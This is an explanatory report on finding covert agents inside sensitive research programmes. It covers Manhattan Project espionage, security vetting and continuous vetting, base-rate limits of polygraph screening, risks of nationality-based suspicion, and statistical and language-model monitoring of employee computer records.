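# Detecting insider espionage against sensitive research programmes

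## What a covert agent in a research programme does, and how one is found

In insider espionage, someone whom an organisation has trusted with information secretly passes it to an outside party. Research programmes attract it because a rival who obtains their results can skip much of the trial and error. Counterintelligence is the work of finding, stopping or misleading another party's spies. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, security innovations from the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War later became standard features of government security programmes.

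### The atomic bomb project

The Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people at sites across the United States, and its leaders wanted to hide its existence from Germany and Japan. An enemy who learned of the bomb might speed up its own bomb programme or send spies and saboteurs, and the weapon would no longer come as a surprise. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* explains that security officers also tried to keep the project secret from the Soviet Union, a wartime ally but a possible later enemy. The project had to hide the size of the effort, the industrial methods that worked and the design of the weapon. The underlying physics was already known, because news of the discovery of fission had spread around the world.

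Its main tool was compartmentalisation. Under the project's regulations, people could have classified information only if they needed it for their job, and only as much as the job required. Employees worked in small teams, each on its own phase, and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army extended the idea to documents and purchasing. It split up plant blueprints so that no one reader could work out the nature of the whole plant, told firms not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers.

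Scientists disliked compartmentalisation, and some thought it did damage. The physicist Leo Szilard told a committee of Congress after the war that the policy had kept the project from realising that it could make enough light uranium for bombs, and that without it the material would have come eighteen months earlier. This was a critic's estimate made in hindsight, and it can't be tested. But the worry extended beyond the policy's opponents to Richard Tolman, scientific adviser to the project's commander, General Leslie Groves. Tolman feared that the rules for exchange between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos might be too strict.

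Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, opened written material to anyone who could work more effectively with it and did not regulate conversation, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it ranged too widely over the project, and the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as contained "inside the fence". Controls on contact with the outside world were severe, with fences, military police, censored mail and travel restrictions. The arrangement was a reasonable defence against outsiders but offered much less protection against a colleague who was spying.

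The project's counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information had reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the official history cited in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). An internal history of 1944 concluded that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, points out that this was wrong. Several people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during the war, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist. None of the three knew about the others, and the project's own agents learned of the spying there only in the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended.

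The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In its history, the department partly attributes the Soviet Union's success in infiltrating the Manhattan Project, where Germany and Japan failed, to communist sympathies. A significant number of Americans, Britons and émigrés held them, and some were willing to help. Compartmentalisation limits how much any one person can give away, but it cannot stop people from passing on what they legitimately learn in their jobs. Greenglass was a machinist, not one of the scientists for whom Groves had agreed to keep the colloquium open, but he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core, and passed on what he knew of it.

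### Who passes the secrets

An insider is a person with authorised access to a programme's people, places, systems or information, which includes contractors and repair staff as well as employees. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, and NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, also count people who used to have access. A covert agent is an insider who secretly passes information to a foreign state or another outside party. The handler is the intelligence officer who directs the agent and receives the material, often through a courier so that agent and officer seldom need to meet.

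Some agents begin as ordinary employees whom an outsider recruits. In October 1942 a leading Communist on the American West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley to stay in his job to learn about the secret work there. A recruiter has to approach people, so a service that watches him may see whom he approaches. The FBI and the project's officers foiled many early Soviet attempts. Greenglass's recruiter was harder to spot because he was family. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* describes how Julius Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law, encouraged him to spy.

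Most of the atomic spies volunteered, usually out of conviction and not for money, so there was no recruitment approach for anyone to observe. In the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York and left a package of secret project documents. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was, so no defector from that service could have named him.

Some agents are planted from the start, applying for the job on behalf of an intelligence service. Vetting is best suited to this kind of agent, which seems to be uncommon. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study of 83 people convicted of removing material from the US Department of Defense, notes that people rarely join an organisation intending to harm it. Services do try to place agents, however. After Greenglass left the Army in 1946, Soviet intelligence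 offered to pay for a degree at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university turned him down.

An unwitting source gives information away without knowing where it will end up, so is not a covert agent. CISA's definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which suits an organisation trying to prevent every kind of loss. For someone hunting a spy, unwitting sources mostly create false leads. In 1943, Manhattan Project agents investigated several clergymen in the South whose sermons had mentioned the energy in uranium 235. The agents traced the reference to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

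Finally, an employee may steal for private gain, to help a new employer, start a business or sell to whoever will pay. Such a thief may have no handler, and so no secret meetings or messages to discover. In data from Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), outsiders had recruited or induced only 14.0% of malicious insiders, and competitors 2.4%. A secret recipient, rather than motive, distinguishes a covert agent from such a thief. Money was the most common motive among the 83 defence cases, followed by ideology, and some of those people were working for foreign states. The defence cases include only people convicted in court, so we can learn little from them about agents who were never caught.

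### What an agent can take

Documents are the obvious target. Brian Regan, arrested in 2001, had carried more than 20,000 pages out of his workplace in a gym bag. Harold Martin, a contractor arrested in 2016, allegedly took 50 terabytes of paper and digital material over two decades. Jaros and colleagues found that people most often carried material out in a bag or other everyday object.

Physical samples can be taken the same way, though someone who checks the stock may notice that they are missing. Know-how is harder to guard because people carry it home in their heads every evening. In 1944 security officers found that a former employee of the Chicago laboratory, by then on Army service in northern Canada, had taken highly classified papers with him. They confiscated the papers and then had him transferred to the Pacific, because he still had the knowledge. People can also reveal secrets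 in conversation, including fragments that mean little to them but are useful to a listener who has heard the rest.

At an AI company, the equivalent of the bomb design includes the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Unlike know-how, the weights are useful even to a recipient who does not understand them.

An agent can copy almost everything on this list, apart from samples, and leave the original in place, so an inventory will show nothing missing. The loss may become apparent only when the other side uses what it obtained, which is too late to prevent it. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier.

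### The five steps

Because nothing is missing, a defender has to look for the person, and this work has five steps. An organisation vets people both before and after giving them access. It monitors how they use that access. At some point it obtains a lead, the first piece of information that suggests a covert agent exists. Investigators then try to identify the agent by listing everyone who fits what they know and eliminating candidates. Finally, they have to prove the case, to a standard that depends on whether they want to reassign, dismiss or convict the person.

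CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* pages use a different sequence, which goes from defining threats to detecting, assessing and managing them, and must also cover workplace violence and sabotage. The five steps here are narrower because they concern one kind of insider, who is actively hiding. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency revised its guide for employers in September 2026, adding material on AI and remote work.

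In February 1943, counterintelligence officers learned that the Soviet Union was getting information about the Berkeley laboratory's work, and further investigation identified the employees responsible. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army then drafted them into harmless posts where it could and kept them under observation. None of these steps required enough evidence for a criminal conviction.

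In August Oppenheimer reported another possible leak. He said that a friend was acting as an intermediary between laboratory employees and the Soviet Union, but he would not name the friend until Groves ordered him to. He then named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of romance languages, who soon lost his university post although investigators had no proof against him. In retrospect, the National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier ever passed on classified information.

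Leads sometimes come from outside the programme. The Department of Energy's *The VENONA Intercepts* describes how American codebreakers exposed several of the atomic spies years later by reading old Soviet cables.

### Why most alarms are false

Covert agents are rare, which limits every method that examines a whole workforce. The base rate is the share of agents in the population examined. A false alarm is an innocent person or action that a test or monitoring system flags. When the base rate is very low, false alarms far outnumber the agents found, even with a good test.

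Call the base rate p. Let s be the share of agents that the test flags, and f the share of innocent people that it flags. The flagged agents then make up sp of the workforce and the flagged innocents f(1 − p). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that a flagged person is an agent:

P(agent | alarm) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The probability that a flagged employee is an agent can be calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is an agent, and that a screening test flags 80% of agents and 5% of innocent people. In a workforce of 10,000, the test flags 8 of the 10 agents and about 500 of the 9,990 other employees. About 1.6% of the people flagged, roughly one in 63, are therefore agents, and the test misses the other two agents.

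The same test gives very different results in other groups:

| Base rate | Share of flagged people who are agents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 20 | 46% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% |

The fourth row shows the effect of a good lead. If investigators have a list of 20 candidates and are sure that exactly one is the agent, a test that was nearly useless across the whole workforce gives close to even odds that a person it flags is the agent.

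The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a similar case for the lie detector. It assumed 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. At a threshold that caught 8 of the spies, the test also flagged 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies then passed. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better accuracy reduces both, but across the ranges the report examined, the base rate mattered more than accuracy or threshold. In one of its examples, a person who fails the test has an 81% chance of being deceptive if investigators already put the chance of guilt at 50%, but only a 0.4% chance in routine screening with one offender per 1,000 people.

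A second test helps, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. Giving the people already flagged another test with the same 80% and 5% rates would raise the share of agents among those who fail both from 1.6% to about 20%. It would also miss more agents, since only 64% of them would fail both. Independence is hard to achieve, because an anxious but innocent employee may well fail two tests that both respond to anxiety. The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods in this way but found no serious studies of it.

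Nobody knows the base rate. The council thought that the rate of major security threats in American security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%, and cited one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. The rate may be higher in a research programme that a capable state has singled out, as it probably was at Los Alamos. But even at one in 100, six out of seven people flagged in the example would be innocent. Each would need investigating, and the programme could hardly do without some of them. The council advised that if agencies screened with the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee.

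## Vetting people before and after they get access

According to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, more than four million people in the United States hold security clearances, which make them eligible to see classified information. The government vets people to keep out those who already mean harm, and to notice when someone it has cleared becomes a risk. The second task is harder, and most American spies on record already held a clearance when they started spying.

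### What a background investigation checks

An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about where they have lived, studied and worked. It also asks about relatives and contacts abroad, foreign travel, debts, arrests, drugs and alcohol. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records, and for the most sensitive jobs they interview the applicant, colleagues and neighbours. An adjudicator then weighs the results under 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances and criminal conduct. Most of the guidelines leave room for judgement, so an applicant who is steadily paying off an old debt can still get a clearance.

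Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, explains that people with a clearance must also sign a legally binding promise not to disclose secrets, and can see a piece of information only if the agency holding it decides that they need to know it. The report is the fourth in a series from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security.

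Agencies can let people start work before their investigation ends, after a preliminary decision based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few of the most productive record checks. Roughly 80% of federal workers going through vetting start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council oversees vetting across the government, and its estimate covers all federal jobs, including those that need no clearance.

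Much of the vetting process depends on people telling the truth. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, had to report his contacts with foreign nationals. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student. They became lovers, and he later gave her secrets about nuclear war plans and missile defence. He listed her on his disclosure forms under a man's version of her name.

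James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, returned to government in 2001, passed a new round of vetting and regained his Top Secret clearance, even though he had been writing paid papers for a contact in China since the late 1990s. His friend Tai Shen Kuo was the go-between. The FBI reached Fondren years later while investigating a different Chinese operation in California. It found Kuo's name in an address book, put Kuo under surveillance, and arrested Kuo at Fondren's house in 2008.

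### From periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

For decades the government repeated the investigation every five or ten years. Biometric Update's *Pentagon’s background check overhaul drags into second decade* describes the current reform as a recognition that these gaps were too long. An employee could run up ruinous debts a year after one check and not be asked about them until the next. Age is another reason to keep checking. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's data who began spying after 1990, about half were 40 or older when they started and only 16% were in their twenties. A check at the start of a career would have come much too early for many of them.

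The reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018 and replaces the repeat investigations with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search official records for the names of enrolled staff and raise an alert when something new turns up. A security officer reviews the alert and can ask for an investigation. One source is Rap Back, a service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file. In February, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, began extending Rap Back to more contractor staff (DCSA, 2026).

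For people with access to secrets, the move from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting is largely complete. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) announced that the government had enrolled its entire national security workforce. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies were already scheduling very few, down from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that contractors must now update their questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

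The rest of the reform is late. Agencies have enrolled 78% of the staff it is meant to cover, and the council expects full enrolment only in September 2028. Even the national security workforce is still on an intermediate version of continuous vetting. The final version, due in fiscal 2028, depends on a new computer system that the Defense Department had planned to finish in 2019 and now expects in 2027 or fiscal 2028. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades. Investigations have become faster, though, with DCSA's average for the quickest 90% of high-risk cases falling from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days by the spring of 2026.

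Continuous vetting also generates alerts that someone has to investigate. In the spring of 2026, the backlog of alerts needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DCSA is gathering more information on how it manages and resolves alerts, after complaints from contractors. An earlier survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 45% of contractors saw no change in their ability to manage risk when taking on staff and 24% felt unable to judge, according to the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*.

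Even with a prompt response, the system can find only what somebody has recorded. Loyal employees with arrests or debts far outnumber spies, so nearly all alerts will concern something other than espionage. Some spies have no such records. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades out of commitment to its revolution and took no money. Cuban intelligence recruited them before he got his clearances, and his clearance rose from Secret to Top Secret while he was working for it.

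### What is known about spies who were caught

Herbig's report covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most had criminal convictions, but she also included people who defected, died or received immunity where the evidence was clear. She divides them by when they began.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
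| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |

Divided loyalties here means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. By the last period, this motive was nearly as common as money. Herbig attributes the rise partly to closer ties across borders and partly to a change in what she counted, since the later cases include more leaks, export violations and unregistered work for foreign governments. That change probably also helps explain why so many of the later offenders held no clearance. Pay is a poor guide to motive. Although 68% of the last group received nothing, about half of the unpaid offenders across the whole study had been intercepted before they could deliver.

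Herbig classes 186 of the 209 as classic spies, meaning people who passed or tried to pass controlled national security information to a foreign government. Of these, 134 (72%) held a clearance when they began spying. Another 10 used what they had learned under an earlier clearance, and 20 relied on an accomplice who had access. Most of the 186 therefore began spying after the government had investigated and approved them.

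Initial vetting may still be useful. Nobody knows how many would-be agents it turned away or discouraged from applying, and people with clearances will always be prominent among spies because they have access to the secrets. A better first investigation might also have stopped some spies. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. The two travelled secretly to Cuba for training in 1985. Montes later became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she spied until her arrest in 2001.

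More importantly, all these figures describe only spies who were caught. Herbig accepts that there are undoubtedly others, and those caught are not a random sample. The FBI watches the embassies where volunteers tend to present themselves, so volunteers may be easier to catch than people whom a professional service has chosen and trained. If there were 100 volunteers and 100 recruits, and the FBI caught 60 of the volunteers and 40 of the recruits, volunteers would make up 60% of the known spies, close to Herbig's latest figure, even though the true split was even. The bias could equally run the other way, for instance if defectors expose mostly recruits.

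The same problem affects the study's finding that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the first period to 18% in the last, which Herbig calls heartening. She groups spies by when they began, so the last group leaves out long-lasting spies who had not yet been caught, such as anyone who started in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015. Velazquez's case became public only in 2013, thirty years after her recruitment and too late for the previous report in the series.

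The study also has no comparison group of loyal employees. It found that 15% of recent spies were divorced or separated when they began spying, but without the corresponding figure for loyal colleagues, this does not show whether divorce makes spying more likely. An organisation that used such a profile as a checklist would mostly flag ordinary middle-aged staff.

### The polygraph as a screening test

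Records and questionnaires miss what people conceal, and several American agencies use the polygraph to try to find it. Sensors track bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares the responses to different questions and infers from the charts, and sometimes from the person's manner, whether the answers were truthful.

The National Research Council explained in its 2003 report that fear of being judged deceptive can affect polygraph readings, but an honest person may feel the same fear, so the readings do not measure lying. Screening is also difficult because there is no known incident to ask about, so the questions have to be general. After a theft, an examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday. A screening question might be whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an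 unauthorised person, and someone who once talked too freely at dinner may not know whether the honest answer is yes. The council saw no sign that any agency had clear and stable criteria for judging such answers.

The research on accuracy is thin. The council relied on 57 studies, all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four simulated screening. It concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people with no training in beating them. It thought accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower.

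Its example of 10,000 employees and 10 spies therefore generously assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen honest person nine times out of ten. The first two rows below repeat the council's results at its two thresholds for failing the test, and the other two rows follow from those by division.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
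|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

Before the test, the chance that any given employee was a spy was 1 in 1,000. Passing at the stricter threshold lowers it only to 1 in 1,245 (last row), so a pass is almost no reassurance. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow.

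A single accuracy figure hides all this. The stricter test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and declared everyone loyal would classify 99.9% correctly.

Defenders of the polygraph reply that it does more than catch liars from their charts. The prospect of a test may deter people who would otherwise apply or spy, and some who take one confess to things that no record would have shown. The council accepted that the polygraph probably has some value of this kind, based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, which are weaker than a controlled comparison. It also pointed out that the benefit depends on people believing in the test, whether or not the test works. The benefit is therefore fragile, since a well-briefed agent has less reason to believe. Cuban intelligence gave Velazquez and Montes practice polygraphs when it trained them in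 1985.

The argument from admissions is the stronger of the two, because investigators can check what someone admits. Confessions seem to play a modest role in catching spies. They account for 9 of the 107 known methods of detection in Herbig's most recent group, and some of those may not have come from a polygraph, while surveillance and tips account for 62. But agencies often hide how they caught someone, and a count of caught spies cannot measure deterrence.

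The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and had asked for the council's advice, cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people produces roughly a tenth as many false alarms. If spies are more likely to be in the most sensitive jobs, a failed test is also more likely to point to a real spy.

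### Nationality and foreign ties

The council found evidence that truthful people who belong to a stigmatised group, or whom others believe to be guilty, may react to a polygraph as liars are expected to. If an agency already suspects employees with family in China, the test could appear to confirm its suspicion.

In the United States, with rare exceptions, only citizens can hold a security clearance, and export law bars foreign nationals from some unclassified projects. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired physics professor at the University of Tennessee, in part because he had let a Chinese and an Iranian student work on Air Force drone research. It is harder to decide how much weight to give foreign birth, relatives or contacts when no rule excludes the person.

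The security case begins with the scale of Chinese intelligence work. In 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said that more than 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology (quoted in House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). The committee also cites warnings about "non-traditional collectors", such as engineers and students who gather information in the course of legitimate work, often unwittingly. The Justice Department says that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (reproduced by the USC US-China Institute). In Herbig's data, China has been the most frequent recipient of American secrets since 1990.

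These figures show where stolen secrets go, but an employer needs to know how likely an employee with ties to China is to be a spy. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom 1,000 have family in China and 10 are spies, 8 of them with family in China. Family ties would then be strongly associated with spying, but 992 of the 1,000 would be innocent, and dismissing all 1,000 would still leave two spies in place.

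A more specific argument is that a foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives. This is plausible, but such coercion is rare in Herbig's cases. She found no one who began spying after 1979 whose only or main motive was coercion. Divided loyalties are much more common, and foreign birth seems to matter there. They played some part for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens in her latest group, compared with 13 of the 44 people born in the United States. Even so, two-thirds of that group were American-born. Her database also excludes non-citizens, so it can't be used to determine how risky foreign staff are.

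The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018, was the most ambitious American attempt to act on the security case. MIT Technology Review counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). By December 2021 about three-quarters of the cases had not led to convictions, though some were still open. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reported only 12 prosecutions and four convictions at universities in nearly three years. In a November 2020 report, the government acknowledged that none of the three academic convictions up to then was for economic espionage, according to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ’s China Initiative*.

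Many of the academic cases were about whether researchers had told funders and universities about their Chinese posts and income, rather than about espionage. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said disclosure cases were numerous because espionage takes longer to investigate. Even if he is right, failing to fill in a form properly is weak evidence of spying. The best-known conviction was of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying to the FBI about his ties to China and failing to report income from a Chinese university. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that treating such cases as espionage "does more harm than good", as quoted in CSET's *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*. According to the same page, the China Initiative also produced some clear cases of economic espionage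 and technology theft.

The first of the academic cases to reach trial was against Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his work with the Beijing University of Technology while he was doing research for NASA. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that the FBI admitted at trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. The government never charged him with espionage. The jury could not agree on the fraud and false-statement charges, and the government said it would retry him. In September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA. Some of the government's evidence showed that he had not tried to hide his work in China.

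The Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" in February 2022 after a review, and ASEE Prism (2022) reports a return to the original emphasis on economic espionage and trade-secret theft. By then the initiative was so unpopular that prosecutors in two cases had tried to keep any mention of it out of court.

The loss of talent is harder to count than convictions. Hu's university cut ties with him shortly after he was charged, and so lost his work long before a court heard the evidence. The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, accepted in testimony to Congress that Chinese espionage was a legitimate concern, but warned that the department's methods were damaging innocent people's lives and would probably harm the American economy. Scientists who see colleagues treated this way may leave the United States or decide not to move there.

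A research programme gets worse results when its vetting rules exclude talented people. Of the three Los Alamos spies Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, only Fuchs was born abroad. A rule against foreign-born staff would have stopped him but missed the other two. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, from the Manhattan Project.

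## Watching how people use the secrets they can reach

A covert agent who passes vetting has the same access as loyal colleagues and differs from them only in how he uses it. User-behaviour monitoring searches records of that use for signs of misuse. It works best against people who take far more than their job requires, and is least effective when they steal only what they would have read anyway.

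### From records to a score

The best-documented monitoring experiment is ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its researchers used the computer records of about 5,500 people at a real company, which they are not allowed to name. Software on each workstation logged when people signed in, which files they opened, what they emailed and printed, which web pages they visited and which programs they ran. This came to about 1,000 actions per person per day (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*).

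Monitoring programmes can combine records of computer activity with other records. Badge entries show whether someone was in the building while their account was in use, and travel records may explain a login from abroad. Senator and colleagues point out that analysts often need personnel files, project assignments and working hours to tell a threat from ordinary work.

Raw logs are too detailed to compare, so the software reduces each person's day to a set of numbers. The ADAMS team defined more than 100, including the number of print jobs, the number of email attachments and the proportion of file activity that involved removable drives. Proportions are useful because a busy day raises every count, whereas copying files to a drive changes the balance between them. Uploads are also worth tracking. Google detected some by Linwei Ding, an engineer who was taking its AI secrets.

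The software then needs a baseline for normal behaviour. It can compare an employee with her own past, with everyone else on the same day, and with a peer group. Suppose an engineer prints 60 pages in a day. That may be far more than usual for her, but unremarkable if the whole company is preparing for an audit. It may stand out again if the other engineers printed nothing. The software can take the peer group from the staff directory or work it out from who emails whom and who shares a printer.

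In ADAMS, ranking each day against the same person's other days gave the best results. This method can miss an agent who was already spying when monitoring began, because the spying is part of his normal pattern.

Finally, the software combines the numbers into one score per person per day. Analysts start with the highest scores, or with every score above a threshold.

### Methods of detection

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever someone copies more than 200 files to a removable drive. Rules are easy to explain to an employee or a court, but they catch only what their authors thought of.

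Statistical anomaly detection does not need a description of the crime. One ADAMS method created fake days by drawing each number, such as emails sent or files opened, separately from the values seen on real days. It then trained a program to tell real days from fake ones. On real days the numbers tend to be correlated, since people who send a lot of email also open a lot of files. If the program classifies a real day as fake, that day has an unusual combination of numbers, even if each number is ordinary.

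Sequence models also account for the order of actions, so they can connect a download on Monday with a transfer out of the company on Friday. They learn to predict or reconstruct normal sequences, and a large error suggests unusual activity. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes one such model, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained only on normal behaviour.

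In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that models built from many simple decision trees often did about as well as deep learning while using much less computing power. The choice of numbers to calculate from the logs mattered more than the model's complexity.

The newest detectors use language models. The software writes out each day's activity as text, and developers train the model further on the records of workers with no known misuse. The score is the model's average surprise at the text:

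score = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the t-th piece of text, n is the number of pieces, and p is the probability the model assigned to that piece given the earlier ones. With natural logarithms, a piece assigned a 50% probability adds 0.7 to the sum, and one assigned 0.1% adds 6.9.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that such a score partly reflects who the worker is. The text for each day included the worker's actions and a profile with department and personality scores. When Angdembay compared insiders' days of misuse with the same people's normal days, the full score was higher on the day of misuse 68% of the time. Counting only the text about behaviour raised this to 85%. Someone with an unusual profile could therefore get a high score every day without doing anything unusual.

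The explanations that come with these scores are also doubtful. Researchers look for patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse, and offer them as the reason for an alert. When Angdembay removed one such set of patterns, the model became worse at predicting behaviour, but the decline was no greater on days of misuse than on normal days.

### The CERT data

Companies rarely share records of their staff, so most researchers, including Angdembay, test their detectors on invented ones. The most widely used is the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData made for ADAMS. The dataset, which has several versions, simulates about 500 days of logins, emails, web browsing and file copying at a fictional organisation, with a few insiders planted among the staff.

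| Version | Employees | Planted insiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 1 in 14 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 1 in 20 |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 1 in 800 |

*Insight-LLM* (2025), a paper on a language-model detector, reports that 7,316 of the 32.8 million recorded actions in version 4.2 belong to the planted misuse.

Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the studies used version 4.2 and less than a quarter used the more realistic 6.2. Testing on version 4.2 makes detectors look better than they are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of insiders and 1% of everyone else. In version 4.2 it would flag 63 insiders and about 9 innocent people, so 87% of its alerts would be correct. In version 6.2 it would flag four or five insiders and about 40 innocent people, so only 10% of its alerts would be correct. Covert agents are probably even rarer in most real organisations.

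The planted misuse is also easy to spot. The makers' *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes* describe the amount of it in version 4.2 as unrealistically high, and state that a change in someone's use of removable drives can be considered significant. A detector that looks for such changes will do well, but only because the makers decided that insiders would behave that way.

Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge in *Bridging the Gap* that they had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings for their simulation by judgement. They say the simulated data can be used to test whether a program finds the heaviest 0.1% of users of removable drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious. Real logs were also messier than the simulated ones.

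The five planted stories in version 6.2 include an employee who uploads files to WikiLeaks after hours, a job-seeker who steals data on a thumb drive and a worker who turns to theft after layoffs. None of the five is about someone who quietly serves a foreign state for years. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the data contain no workplace chat, project tickets or code reviews, which make up much of the record at a modern technology company. Newer simulations can include these, but researchers still have to invent the threats. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), a language model wrote the log messages, 1% of which were threats.

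### A test on real staff records

ADAMS went further by hiding invented crimes in genuine records. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes the method. A separate team of insider-threat specialists wrote stories based on known cases and added the resulting actions to the logs of real employees. The researchers building the detectors learned which actions were planted only after handing in their results. The planted actions affected about 0.08% of person-days (one employee's activity on one day).

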